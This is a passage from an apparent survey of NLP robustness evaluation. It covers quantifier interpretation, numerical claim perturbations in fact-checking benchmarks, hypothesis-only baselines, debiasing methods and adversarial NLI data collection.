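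Choi analysed 3,113 SNLI and MultiNLI pairs, each labelled by 100 people, and found that negation, quantifiers and monotonicity explained only about 3 to 5% of the variation in disagreement. The sample contains only pairs on which the original annotators had disagreed, so the share could be different for ordinary pairs. It could also be different for pairs made with an all-to-some template, since every sentence the template produces falls in the disputed case.

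Recent language models don't read "some" consistently. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) asked models what a speaker who says "Some boys play" believes. With step-by-step reasoning switched off, Qwen3-8B chose the "not all" reading for 38.8% of such sentences. The share was 52.0% when the researchers interrupted its reasoning after 128 tokens, and 1.1% when it finished reasoning.

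Reasoning made 30 of the 40 open models more literal about "some", "or" or both. It also lowered GPT-5's share of "not all" readings by 20.6 points but raised DeepSeek-V4-Pro's by 8.9 points. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, reasoning raised that share by 21.2 points in a yes-or-no format but lowered it by about 5 points with three options.

If a model reasons before answering, its score on an all-to-some test could therefore rise just because it has switched to the interpretation used for the labels. Kou and colleagues recommend reporting which interpretation a model chose alongside its accuracy.

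### "Many", "few" and fairer labels

"Many" and "few" have no fixed boundary even in formal semantics. *Quantification and object perception in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2025) defines "many *A* are *B*" as true if *n*(*A* ∩ *B*) exceeds a threshold that depends on the context. For example, fifty visitors in a day are many for a village museum but few for the Louvre.

Test makers have set very different limits for "few". Cui and colleagues define it as less than half, while *VAQUUM* (2025) mentions an earlier test with a limit of 17%. One GQNLI premise is that between 50 and 65% of Americans worry about global warming. The supposedly correct label for the hypothesis "A few people from America do not worry about global warming" is entailment, but the remainder is more than 100 million people, so a model could reasonably reject the hypothesis.

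A test maker can avoid most of these disputes with a few precautions:

- Write "at least one" or "some but not all" when the difference matters, or choose evidence for which both readings give the same label. If six of twelve galleries opened in 2001, "some" is supported either way.
- Replace "many" and "few" with numbers, or use only extreme cases.
- State the intended reading in the prompt. If the aim is to find out how a model normally reads "some", record its choice without counting either reading as an error.
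- Have people check the computed labels. All three workers agreed with the computed label for only 3,354 of the 15,339 pairs collected for MED, and Yanaka and colleagues used only those. Some of the others were unnatural sentences and not disputed inferences.

Another option is to give implied conclusions their own label, as *Entailed Between the Lines* does. "Not all the students passed" would then count as implied by "Some students passed" but not as explicitly entailed by it.

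### Thin evidence on recent models

There is little evidence on how language models of 2025 and 2026 handle replaced quantifiers, apart from how they read "some". Much of it concerns syllogisms, short arguments such as "All *A* are *B*, all *B* are *C*, so all *A* are *C*". *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) reports that most of the models it tested did better when the logical answer agreed with intuition. People show a similar bias. Hasan and colleagues describe a 2024 study by Jiang and colleagues in which changing the names or quantifiers in such problems altered models' performance, although the logic stayed the same.

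The low scores on GQNLI and MED come from 2019 to 2022 encoders, so the strongest models of late 2026 may not fail in the same way. The recent results closest to monotonicity are the low ScoNe scores of two small Llama models. Researchers still build tests from monotonicity replacements. *Analyzing Large Language Models on Japanese Focus Particle Inference* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to generate examples of such replacements and kept only the natural ones.

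## Altered numbers in real claims given to large language models

There is more evidence on how recent models handle exact numbers than on how they handle "most" or "some". In *NumPert*, Aarnes and Setty (2025) altered the numbers in real claims that professional fact-checkers had judged, then tested whether models such as GPT-5 changed their verdicts.

The claims come from *QuanTemp* (V, Anand and colleagues, 2024), a dataset of 15,514 claims with numbers or dates, collected from 45 fact-checking organisations. About 58% are false, 19% are true and 23% have conflicting evidence. Politicians, journalists and social media users made these claims for their own purposes, so the claims lack the repetitive sentence forms of FEVER.

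Real claims can also be false for reasons unrelated to the number. One QuanTemp claim is that under a Republican tax plan, US families making $86,000 would see an average tax increase of $794. The evidence contains both figures, but the increase applies to only 8 million households. Changing the number in a false claim therefore rarely makes it true, and Aarnes and Setty only tested label changes from "true" to "false".

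They left out the conflicting claims, leaving 260 true and 604 false ones, and supplied gold evidence with the fact-checkers' summaries removed. The test therefore omits the search for evidence, which V, Prabhu and Anand (2025), in *A Benchmark for Open-Domain Numerical Fact-Checking Enhanced by Claim Decomposition*, consider a crucial skill of human fact-checkers.

### Six edits to one claim

The follow-up study, *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification* (Aarnes and Setty, 2026), uses the claim that the US unemployment rate fell to 3.5% in February 2020. The evidence gives the same rate. The table shows how the six edits could change "3.5%".

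| Edit | Claim stays true | Claim becomes false |
|---|---|---|
| Number words | three point five percent | three point eight five percent |
| Approximation | about 3.5% | about 5% |
| Range | between 3 and 4% | between 5 and 6% |
| Random value | | 8.1% |
| Minus sign | | −3.5% |
| Masking | | #### |

Only the first three edits have a version that keeps the claim true. For the false version of number words, the *NumPert* rule is to raise the value by 10% and write it out, but some published examples show much larger changes, such as 5,000,000 dollars to "fifty million dollars".

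Approximation is the only edit with a specific rule for dates, which is to round them to the nearest decade. To make a claim false, the edit multiplies the number by 0.5, 0.6, 1.4 or 1.5 before rounding. Applied literally to the year 2019, this could give "about 1010" or "about 3030", which would be a poor test of how well a model understands dates. Aarnes and Setty checked the edited claims by hand and removed invalid ones, so they may have removed such cases.

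The number-word edit does not change dates, and the minus-sign edit applies only to percentages. The descriptions of the other three edits neither exclude dates nor give a special rule for them. None of the six edits requires date arithmetic like that in the FEVER 2.0 contest.

### A preference for "false"

The next table shows accuracy on true claims before and after an edit made them false, with no examples in the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash ran with its reasoning mode off.

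| Model | Unedited | Approximation | Number words | Range | Random value | Minus sign | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 76.15 | 93.53 | 86.38 | 92.02 | 89.20 | 33.33 | 19.72 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 82.69 | 95.29 | 83.57 | 93.09 | 96.71 | 54.90 | 25.82 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 87.32 | 87.65 | 68.54 | 82.45 | 91.08 | 62.75 | 10.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 85.38 | 68.24 | 56.81 | 75.00 | 78.87 | 25.49 | 11.27 |

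GPT-5 did better on four kinds of falsified claim than on the unedited ones. A model that leans towards answering "false" gains points on every kind of falsified claim and loses them on unedited claims that are true, so the higher scores don't mean that wrong numbers are easier to judge than right ones.

GPT-5 called about 24% of the unedited true claims false. If it had ignored the edits, it would still have scored about 24% on the falsified claims. It scored far higher, 89.20%, when the numbers were replaced with random values, so it did respond to wrong numbers. It scored slightly lower, 19.72%, when the numbers were masked, so masking a number did not make it more likely to reject the claim.

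The versions that keep a claim true help to separate a real comparison of numbers from a general preference for "false".

| Model | Number words, made false | Number words, kept true | Range, made false | Range, kept true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 86.38 | 77.00 | 92.02 | 73.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 83.57 | 79.81 | 93.09 | 43.92 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.54 | 86.38 | 82.45 | 70.21 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 56.81 | 92.96 | 75.00 | 79.79 |

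Gemini scored highest on false ranges but rejected more than half of the true ones. Averaged across true and false ranges, Gemini scored 68.5%, GPT-4o-mini 77.4% and GPT-5 82.7%, although GPT-4o-mini scored 18 points lower than Gemini on false ranges alone. Some of the rejected ranges may just have been awkward to read, such as the follow-up's example "over 25–35 million filed", which few people would write.

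Examples in the prompt can increase a model's preference for "false". Aarnes and Setty tried a prompt with one false, altered claim for each of the six edits. With reasoning switched on, Gemini's accuracy rose from 58.82% to 88.24% on minus signs and from 82.63% to 86.85% on falsified number words, perhaps because it read numbers more strictly. But it also rejected more true claims, and its accuracy fell from 71.54% to 63.08% on unedited true claims and from 61.70% to 54.79% on true ranges.

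### Is a claim with a missing number false?

All the models did badly on masked numbers, but the labels may be at fault. In one example from the prompt just described, the claim is that Wembley Stadium has a seating capacity of "######", and the capacity in the evidence is 90,000. The label is "false", but the claim contains no number that could conflict with 90,000.

A reader could understand the symbols in at least three ways:

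- as a blank to fill in from the evidence, which makes the claim true
- as a missing piece of the claim, which leaves nothing definite to verify
- as a failure to state the correct capacity, which makes the claim false if anything short of the full fact counts as false

Models often treated the masking symbols as a placeholder for a number. One masked claim says that a state government spent more than "$########" on vehicles. Gemini found a figure of more than $11 million in the evidence and answered "true". When the prompt included the altered examples, it answered "false" because the claim was "inherently un-verifiable". Aarnes and Setty count that as the right answer for the right reason, but an unverifiable claim isn't necessarily false. FEVER has a "not enough info" label for such cases, while this test allows only "true" and "false".

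Schuster, Fisch and Barzilay (2021), in *Get Your Vitamin C! Robust Fact Verification with Contrastive Evidence*, treat missing words differently in their dataset. They identify the decisive words in a piece of evidence by masking as few words as possible until the label becomes "not enough information". They mask the evidence and not the claim, but the same reasoning applies, because two numbers can't be compared if either is missing.

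A fact-checking system probably shouldn't confirm a claim whose number is missing. "False" is a defensible label if it means "don't confirm this", but the prompt's only question is whether the claim is true or false. If checkers rejected the labels on the masked claims, this edit would have a correctness rate and potency of zero under the scoring that Thorne and colleagues used for FEVER attacks.

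The labels for minus signs are easier to defend. If unemployment was 3.5%, a rate of −3.5% is false. But an unemployment rate can't be negative, so a reader might well assume a typing error. Aarnes and Setty found that models often dismissed the sign as a misplaced hyphen. There were only 51 such claims, and GPT-5 got 17 right.

Ordinary numbers can also cause disputes. In one falsified claim, New York gets about $13,200 in federal money per COVID-19 case, but the figure in the evidence is $12,000. Gemini first called the claim "essentially true, even with minor discrepancies". A human fact-checker might also tolerate a 10% error if the argument didn't depend on it.

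Words like "over" cause a clearer problem. In one of the follow-up's examples, "over 30 million filed" becomes "over 10–15 million filed" and is labeled "false". But if more than 30 million people filed, more than 15 million did. FEVER's guidelines allow for this, as in the Academy Awards example.

### GPT-5.4 Pro without the disputed edits

The follow-up reports that GPT-5.4 Pro averaged 73.96% on falsified claims, while Qwen3-8B, a much smaller model, averaged 97.67% after training on all six edits. These averages are calculated differently. The individual scores for GPT-5.4 Pro are consistent with 723 correct out of 992 valid answers, or 72.9%. The published 73.96% matches only if the unedited true claims are included, whereas Qwen's average covers only edited claims.

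The disputed edits matter much more. GPT-5.4 Pro scored 17.00% on masked numbers and 39.22% on minus signs, but between 86% and 94% on each of the other four edits. The averages in the table are recalculated from the published scores. Qwen3-0.6B is an even smaller model with the same training.

| Claims | GPT-5.4 Pro | Trained Qwen3-8B | Trained Qwen3-0.6B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Falsified, all six edits | 72.9 | 97.7 | 88.4 |
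| Falsified, without masking and minus signs | 90.3 | 97.0 | 84.5 |
| Edited but kept true | 80.3 | 91.4 | 86.6 |
| Unedited, true | 78.1 | 93.2 | 84.8 |

Without the two disputed edits, the gap between GPT-5.4 Pro and Qwen3-8B shrinks from about 25 points to less than 7. Qwen3-0.6B goes from 15 points ahead of GPT-5.4 Pro to 6 points behind. The evidence that even frontier models are brittle when numbers change therefore comes largely from claims with missing numbers or stray minus signs. GPT-5.4 Pro still accepted about one in ten of the other falsified claims, a meaningful error rate for a fact-checking tool.

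Qwen3-8B remains ahead in every row, so its lead isn't just a preference for "false". But it also leads by 15 points on unedited true claims, which contain no altered number to detect. Like RoBERTa on MultiNLI, it had the advantage of training on data labelled the same way. GPT-5.4 Pro had only a short instruction, and it is older than the strongest models of late 2026, which may do better.

### Training on altered numbers

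Ordinary training on QuanTemp made Qwen3-8B far worse at detecting altered numbers. Aarnes and Setty trained the model with QLoRA, which adjusts small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed.

| Training data | Unedited, true | Falsified | Edited but kept true |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86.35 | 62.80 | 84.92 |
| Unedited claims only | 95.83 | 8.65 | 95.78 |
| Unedited claims and all six edits | 93.18 | 97.67 | 91.38 |

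After training on unedited claims alone, the model labelled 4% of the original true claims false and only 9% of the falsified ones, so the altered number hardly affected its answer. Aarnes and Setty conclude that this training teaches a model to confirm the wording of a claim without checking it.

The evidence may also have contributed, because a text written to check a claim can reveal the writer's opinion of it. One sample in *NumPert* begins by quoting the claim in full. A model could then learn to recognise favourable and unfavourable articles, which would work on the original claims but fail when someone changes the claim and not the article. V and colleagues excluded more than 150 fact-checking domains from QuanTemp's web searches to avoid such a shortcut.

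Training on all six edits largely fixed the problem and lowered accuracy on unedited true claims by less than three points. The model reached 100% on masked numbers, but to do this it only had to learn that "####" means "false", without comparing the claim with the evidence.

Aarnes and Setty tested whether the training carries over to unfamiliar edits by leaving out one edit at a time. The next table gives the accuracy on the omitted edit, with the untrained model for comparison.

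| Edit left out of training | Made false: trained | Made false: untrained | Kept true: trained | Kept true: untrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking | 13.43 | 8.87 | | |
| Number words | 62.04 | 69.59 | 93.06 | 87.44 |
| Minus sign | 67.31 | 27.27 | | |
| Random value | 93.98 | 86.98 | | |
| Range | 95.26 | 82.35 | 65.79 | 85.29 |
| Approximation | 97.84 | 85.05 | 53.96 | 80.51 |

Training on the other edits didn't help much with masked claims. This would make sense if labeling masked claims "false" is a convention, because a model can't learn that convention by comparing numbers. Number words also need their own training examples, probably because the model has to learn that "three hundred fifty" and "350" are the same number.

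The model trained without approximations rejected nearly half of the true claims that contained "about", apparently because it had learned to reject numbers written in unfamiliar ways. Averaged over true and falsified claims, its accuracy on approximations was 75.9%, compared with 82.8% for the untrained model. The averages for ranges and number words were also slightly lower after training. Aarnes and Setty call approximation redundant in training, but transfer to ranges and approximations seems almost perfect only on the falsified claims.

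These comparisons favour the untrained model because its scores exclude answers in the wrong format, which made up about 18% of its answers on falsified claims and 10% on claims kept true. If those counted as errors, the trained models would probably score higher, but part of their lead would come from reliable formatting rather than from comparing numbers better.

The tendency to reject true claims that have been edited is even clearer after training on a single type of edit. A model trained only on unedited claims and claims with random values scored 97.69% on new random values but accepted just 18.42% of the true claims rewritten as ranges.

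Aarnes and Setty argue that the models trained on all six edits compare quantities, because the improvement was largest for small changes. Accuracy rose by 7.50 points for numbers within 10% of the original, compared with 2.91 points for numbers more than 100% away from it. A model that only recognised edited text should improve by the same amount for changes of any size, or most where the change is obvious.

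But the untrained model already scored 96.69% on the largest changes, which left little room for improvement. Training removed about 62% of the untrained model's errors on the smallest changes and 88% on the largest. This fits a model that compares numbers roughly and still has trouble with close ones, but it doesn't rule out some reliance on signs of editing.

### Spanish claims and another English dataset

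The benefit carried over to Spanish without any Spanish training data. The test used 2,633 claims from the 2025 edition of CheckThat!, a fact-checking contest. Accuracy on falsified claims rose from 73.71% to 97.07%. Accuracy on claims kept true barely changed, from 79.04% to 79.55%, so the training didn't simply make the model reject more claims.

The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the untrained model gave a valid answer to only 175 of the 717 falsified claims. Counting the invalid answers as errors lowers its score to 17.99%. For minus signs, the reported rise from 35.29% to 100% seems to start from six correct answers out of 17. The Spanish test has no masked claims, so the dispute about them doesn't affect it. *The CLEF-2026 CheckThat! Lab* (2026) again includes a task on numerical and temporal claims.

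On AVeriTeC, a dataset of real English claims, training didn't improve accuracy. The untrained model scored 95.31% and the trained one 93.20%, and the difference wasn't statistically significant on the questions that both answered validly. The trained model's only clear advantage was that all its answers were valid, compared with 62.5% of the untrained model's. The test used only 119 original claims, and a language model had written the evidence passages from AVeriTeC's questions and answers.

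### Changing the evidence instead of the claim

A model gains no accuracy by favoring "false" if each claim appears once with evidence that supports it and once with evidence that refutes it. VitaminC, the dataset by Schuster and colleagues, pairs claims with evidence in this way, using real revisions to Wikipedia. One revision raised the number of confirmed coronavirus cases in Germany from 349 to 444. The claim that there were more than 400 cases is false according to the old sentence and true according to the new one.

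The full dataset has more than 400,000 pairs of claims and evidence, including some with invented revisions. Schuster and colleagues found that a model trained on FEVER changed its verdict only 56% of the time when the evidence changed. Adding VitaminC to the training data raised this to 86%. Training on VitaminC also helped against attacks on the claims themselves. On claims from the FEVER 2.0 contest, with gold evidence, one encoder scored 72.58% after training on FEVER and 82.51% after training on VitaminC.

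Aarnes and Setty tested their models on 11,887 VitaminC examples in which the revision changed a number. These include 5,227 pairs with the same claim and opposite labels. A pair counts as correct only if the model labels both examples correctly, so a model that ignored the evidence would score zero on pairs.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | VitaminC, single examples | VitaminC, pairs | QuanTemp |
|---|---|---|---|
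| None | 90.96 | 84.25 | |
| QuanTemp with all six edits | 78.35 | 54.45 | 97.52 |
| VitaminC | 98.05 | 96.56 | 80.86 |
| Both | 98.25 | 97.15 | 98.20 |

The model that detected nearly every altered number in QuanTemp did much worse here than the untrained model. It wrongly confirmed the claim in 31.5% of pairs and wrongly rejected it in 15.0%. For example, it accepted that a film had "grossed more than $25 million" when the evidence put the figure at $24.9 million. According to Aarnes and Setty, it checked whether the two numbers were close, not which was larger.

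This strategy works on the altered QuanTemp claims because the edits move the number away from the evidence. It would even be scored as correct on claims like "over 10–15 million", which is a true lower bound but is labelled false just because it is far from the actual number.

Part of the loss may also come from answering without reasoning. The untrained model wrote several hundred tokens before each verdict, while the trained model gave its verdict immediately, even when the prompt asked for steps. A prompt explaining that a claim of "more than" requires a larger number raised the trained model's pair accuracy to 69.16%, still 15 points below the untrained model's.

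Training on both datasets solved the problem on both tests. The model can evidently learn to compare numbers in either setting, but which comparison it learns depends on its training examples.

### Number words and other edits to FEVER claims

Writing a number in words also lowered accuracy in *FactEval* (Mamta and Cocarascu, 2025), though the cause is less clear. Mamta and Cocarascu edited FEVER claims in 16 ways meant to preserve the label, and left the evidence unchanged. The table shows accuracy for a fine-tuned BERT and three language models given no examples in the prompt.

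| Edit | BERT | Llama 3 8B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94.01 | 57.43 | 72.73 | 77.44 |
| "23" becomes "twenty-three" | 81.58 | 47.21 | 70.22 | 74.70 |
| "did not" becomes "didn't" | 81.36 | 47.55 | 70.32 | 75.74 |
| "didn't" becomes "did not" | 81.82 | 47.30 | 70.38 | 75.89 |
| Adding "and true is true" three times | 80.26 | 44.73 | 66.51 | 74.14 |
| Look-alike symbols, as in "M3xican", at the higher rate | 48.65 | 37.45 | 46.58 | 50.89 |

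Number words and the two opposite changes to "did not" give almost identical results, with BERT losing 12 to 13 points on each. These edits affect different claims, since the first needs a digit and the others need a particular form of "not", so the similar losses suggest a common cause. The edited versions may cover a different selection of claims, or the editing program may have changed the formatting, as some published examples have lost their capital letters or gained spaces around punctuation. The figures are therefore weak evidence that number words confuse the models.

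The look-alike symbols had a much larger effect, which a shared cause of that size can't explain. But like typing errors, they show little about how a model compares numbers.

Mamta and Cocarascu also report that all the models did better on claims without dates, but in their own results Gemma scored about two points higher on claims with dates in two of three settings.

Training on edited claims helped BERT most with the edits that had lowered its accuracy most. At the lower rate of look-alike symbols, its accuracy rose from 51.67% to 78.96%. Putting edited examples in Mistral's prompt raised its accuracy from 51.72% to 64.18% on those symbols but lowered it from 81.80% to 80.45% on number words.

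## Predicting the label without the evidence or with words removed

Removing something a reader would need, such as the premise or all the nouns, tests for surface cues more directly than a template attack does. Nobody can tell from the hypothesis "The man is not asleep" alone whether an unseen photo caption, the premise, contradicts it. If a model does much better than guessing when given only the hypotheses, they must contain clues to their own labels.

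### Hypotheses without premises

Two groups trained hypothesis-only models, which receive only the second sentence of each pair. Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, used fastText, a simple classifier that counts words and pairs of adjacent words. Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018), in *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, used InferSent, one of the models in the stress tests. The last column of the table shows the majority-class baseline, the accuracy of always choosing the most common label.

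| Dataset | Source of the hypotheses | Classifier | Hypothesis only (%) | Commonest label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | workers wrote them to order | fastText | 67.0 | 34.3 |
| SNLI | workers wrote them to order | InferSent | 69.0 | 34.3 |
| MultiNLI | workers wrote them to order | fastText | 53.9 | 35.4 |
| MultiNLI | workers wrote them to order | InferSent | 55.5 | 35.5 |
| SciTail | science exam questions and answers | InferSent | 66.6 | 60.0 |
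| SICK | rules applied to existing sentences | InferSent | 56.9 | 56.9 |
| SPR | templates about people and things | InferSent | 86.6 | 65.4 |

Given only the hypothesis, InferSent beat the baseline on six of the ten datasets Poliak and colleagues tested. The largest relative gains were on SNLI and MultiNLI, where people had written each hypothesis to fit a given label. Its accuracy was about twice the baseline on SNLI and more than one and a half times the baseline on MultiNLI. On SPR, it also beat the best published model with access to both sentences, which scored 80.6%. The SPR result has a less worrying explanation, which is that anyone who knows the words can label some hypotheses, such as "Experts were sentient" and "The campaign was sentient", without a premise.

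In another dataset, FN+, the clue was bad grammar. A program generated the hypotheses by swapping in paraphrases, and hypotheses with faulty swaps mostly got the label "not entailed". Of 50 hypotheses that the model correctly labelled "entailed", 88% were grammatical, compared with 20% of those it correctly labelled "not entailed". A template that produces clumsy sentences for only one label would create the same clue.

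Poliak and colleagues measured how strongly a word goes with a label by dividing the number of times it occurs with that label by the number of times it occurs at all:

*p*(*l* | *w*) = count(*w*, *l*) / count(*w*).

The table lists some of the SNLI words with the highest values. The figures in brackets are *p*(*l* | *w*) and the word's total count.

| Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|
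| instrument (90%, 20) | tall (93%, 44) | sleeping (88%, 108) |
| touching (83%, 12) | competition (88%, 24) | Nobody (100%, 52) |
| least (90%, 10) | because (83%, 23) | alone (90%, 50) |
| Humans (88%, 8) | birthday (85%, 20) | cat (84%, 49) |

Most of these words point to an easy way of writing the hypothesis. A worker can get an entailment by replacing "guitar" with "instrument", and a neutral hypothesis by adding a reason or an adjective that the caption doesn't mention. "Sleeping" contradicts almost any activity, and "cat" contradicts the many captions about dogs. Gururangan and colleagues suspect that the two-dog example in SNLI's instructions encouraged some of these habits, since it changes "dogs" to "animals" and adds "to catch a stick".

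None of the strongest cues is very common. Of the five words most tied to contradiction in MultiNLI, the most frequent occurs in only 7.6% of contradictions. A classifier that gets half or two-thirds of the labels right must therefore combine many weak cues, including the length of the hypothesis. In SNLI, the median neutral hypothesis has nine words, while 60% of entailed ones have seven or fewer.

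Hypotheses contain even stronger cues to the label when language models write them. Proebsting and Poliak (2025) gave SNLI's instructions to GPT-4, Llama 2 and Mistral 7B in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*. A BERT model given only the hypotheses labelled 86 to 96% of them correctly, compared with 72% for SNLI. GPT-4 used "swimming" in more than 16,000 hypotheses, 92% of them contradictions, and often wrote "swimming in a pool".

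### How "not" becomes evidence for contradiction

Suppose a training set has 3,000 hypotheses, 1,000 for each label, and that workers used "not" mainly to write contradictions. (The counts are invented.)

| | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With "not" | 20 | 30 | 150 | 200 |
| Without "not" | 980 | 970 | 850 | 2,800 |

When a hypothesis contains "not", the probability of contradiction is 150/200, or 75%, compared with 33% for hypotheses in general. Training makes a model assign higher probability to the labels in the data, so it will raise the score for "contradiction" whenever "not" appears, unless the model can already predict the label from the premise.

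The cue is strong but adds little accuracy on its own. A model that answers "contradiction" when "not" appears and "entailment" otherwise gets 150 + 980 = 1,130 right, or 37.7%. If "nobody" occurs ten times, always in contradictions, then *p*(*l* | *w*) is 100%, but using that word alone would raise accuracy only a third of a percentage point above the 33.3% expected from guessing.

### Claims without evidence

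FEVER's claims have the same weakness. In *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models*, Schuster, Shah and colleagues (2019) trained BERT on the claims alone. It labelled 61.7% of the development claims correctly, compared with 33.3% for guessing. NSMN, the classifier from UNC's contest system, used the evidence as well and scored only 8 points higher than BERT.

To find the cues, Schuster and colleagues ranked pairs of words by local mutual information, which favours cues that are both strong and frequent:

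LMI(*w*, *l*) = *p*(*w*, *l*) × log(*p*(*l* | *w*) / *p*(*l*)).

In the invented example, "not" would score about eleven times as high as "nobody". The table lists some of the top pairs for refuted claims in FEVER.

| Word pair | Refuted in training data (%) | Refuted in development data (%) |
|---|---|---|
| did not | 83 | 90 |
| yet to | 90 | 96 |
| refused to | 87 | 97 |
| failed to | 88 | 96 |
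| unable to | 88 | 95 |

Only three of the ten highest-ranked pairs contain "not". FEVER's interface discouraged annotators from using the word, and they may have turned to other stock phrases instead. These work as cues too, so a model could link negation with "refuted" without relying on "not". That association could also have contributed to the low scores on negated FEVER claims.

General knowledge seems to explain less of the claim-only score. InferSent reached 57.3% with word vectors trained on a large body of text and 54.1% with random vectors, which contain no such knowledge.

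### A test set that cancels the cue

Schuster and colleagues then built a test in which the claim is useless on its own. For each FEVER claim and its evidence, they wrote a second claim and second evidence that contradict the originals. Combining both claims with both pieces of evidence gives four pairs:

| | Evidence: he was at Plato's Academy in Athens | Evidence: he never visited Athens |
|---|---|---|
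| Claim: Aristotle spent time in Athens | supported | refuted |
| Claim: Aristotle did not visit Athens | refuted | supported |

As in the VitaminC pairs, each claim appears once with each label, so "did not" occurs equally often in supported and refuted pairs. The full symmetric set has 956 pairs, built from 239 originals. Two annotators agreed with the labels on 94% of a sample. FEVER's rule on dual citizenship makes some labels doubtful. For example, one cross pair combines the claim that Tim Roth is an English actor with evidence that he is an American actor.

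The next table gives accuracy on supported and refuted claims, before and after a repair that changes the weights of training examples.

| Model | FEVER | New pairs | FEVER, reweighted | New pairs, reweighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NSMN | 81.8 | 58.7 | | |
| ESIM | 80.8 | 55.9 | 76.0 | 59.3 |
| BERT | 86.2 | 58.3 | 84.6 | 61.6 |

The models lost 23 to 28 points. Scores just under 60% may be better than they look beside the 50% expected from guessing between two labels, because the published scores cover only the generated pairs. If that means the three new pairs in each group of four, the balance is no longer exact. A model that used only the claim, and labelled the original claim correctly, would get one of the three right, or 33%. By that standard, all three models used the evidence considerably.

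Some of the loss may also come from the false evidence. BERT was trained on Wikipedia before it was given any FEVER claims, so a text that denies Aristotle ever visited Athens conflicts with what BERT may have learned from Wikipedia.

The repair gives each training example *i* an extra weight *α*ᵢ ≥ 0, so that training minimises

Σᵢ (1 + *α*ᵢ) × *L*(*x*ᵢ, *y*ᵢ),

where *L* is the ordinary loss on one example. In the invented data, multiplying the weight of the 20 entailments with "not" by 7.5 and of the 30 neutral hypotheses by 5 would make each group count as 150. "Not" would then go equally with all three labels. Real sentences contain many words at once, so Schuster and colleagues used an optimiser to find weights that reduce the association for all phrases together, with a penalty on large weights. It lowered the share of "did not" that goes with "refuted" from 83% to 35%.

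Removing nearly all of the measured association raised accuracy on the new pairs by only about three points. The weights balance short phrases, so a model can still learn from longer patterns or combinations. Accuracy on ordinary FEVER claims fell by 1.6 points for BERT and 4.8 for ESIM, as one would expect if the cues had been helping.

A later method, product of experts, recovered more. It trains a claim-only model and a full model together by multiplying their predicted probabilities. The full model learns little from examples that the claim-only model already gets right, so it learns more from the others. Only the full model is used for testing. *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora* (2019) reports a gain of 9.8 points on the symmetric test. *Learning from others' mistakes* (2020) replaced the claim-only model with a small, weak model that receives the whole input,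 so nobody has to identify the cue beforehand. This raised BERT's score from 55.1% to 60.0% but lowered its score on ordinary claims by nearly four points. Researchers still use hypothesis-only models in this way, as in *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026).

### Does a model with the premise use the cue?

A hypothesis-only model can use only cues in the hypothesis. A model that also gets the premise may learn the same cues or may learn to compare the two sentences. High hypothesis-only accuracy shows that the shortcut exists in the data, but not that the full model uses it.

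Gururangan and colleagues tested whether models that see both premise and hypothesis also use the shortcut. They split the test data into "easy" pairs, which fastText had labelled correctly from the hypothesis alone, and "hard" pairs, which it had mislabelled. The best model they tested scored 93.4% on the easy pairs and 72.7% on the hard pairs in SNLI, and 87.6% and 64.1% in MultiNLI. They concluded that the models rely heavily on cues in the hypothesis. But a model that relied only on fastText's cues would score zero on the hard pairs, so the 72.7% is also evidence that the model used the premise.

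Editing the premise shows more clearly whether a model uses it. In *Partial-input baselines show that NLI models can ignore context, but they don't*, Srikanth and Rudinger (2022) took 300 SNLI pairs that simple models could solve through cues and rewrote each premise to change the correct label. In one pair, the hypothesis is that a little girl is riding her ox in a desert. She is in a lush green field in the original premise and in the Sahara in the new one. A model that used only the hypothesis would repeat its old answer and be wrong.

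A RoBERTa model trained on ordinary SNLI labelled about 73% of the edited pairs correctly. It scored 90% when the label changed from contradiction to entailment, but 42% when it changed from neutral to entailment. Cues for contradiction therefore rarely prevented the model from accepting a supported hypothesis, while cues for "neutral", such as an added purpose or detail, may be harder to override. Each of these percentages comes from just 50 pairs.

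Elazar, Paranjape and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals*, automated this kind of test by replacing the premise with one from another pair chosen at random. Two unrelated sentences are nearly always neutral, so a model that had answered "entailment" or "contradiction" should change its answer. Models fine-tuned on RTE changed their answer at least 97% of the time. On MultiNLI, the rate ranged from 47 to 82%, depending on the model, so these models evidently kept many answers that the new premise couldn't justify.

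The test can miss other shortcuts. A model that relies on word overlap, the shortcut that HANS tests for, would pass easily because two random sentences share few words. The test also doesn't suit SNLI, whose captions are so alike that only 70% of a sample of random pairs were really neutral.

Adding pairs with random premises to the training data raised one model's rate on MultiNLI from 71.5% to 99.7% without lowering its ordinary accuracy. The model could have learned this just by detecting that the two sentences were about different topics.

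RoBERTa also relies on cues in the hypothesis when the premise contains no useful information. *Don't Learn, Ground* (2025) reports that, under this condition, it scored 23.3 points higher on SNLI's easy hypotheses than on the hard ones, and did worse than guessing on the hard ones. Together, the studies suggest that full models use both the premise and these cues, in proportions that depend on the training data. Srikanth and Rudinger call a high hypothesis-only score a warning sign, which seems about right.

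### ANLI: hypotheses written to fool a model

One way to get fewer cues is to reject hypotheses that a model finds easy. Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, collected the ANLI dataset in three rounds, each of which worked as follows:

1. A paid worker gets a short passage and a target label, and writes a hypothesis to fit.
2. A model labels the pair, and the worker sees the probability it assigned to each label.
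3. If the model is right, the worker tries again, up to 5 times in the first round and 10 in later ones.
4. If the model is wrong, two other people check the label, and a third decides if they disagree.
5. The researchers add the new pairs to the training data and train a stronger model for the next round.

The test sets contain only errors that people confirmed. One passage explains that melee weapons are for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The model wrongly accepted the hypothesis that melee weapons are good for both hand-to-hand and ranged combat.

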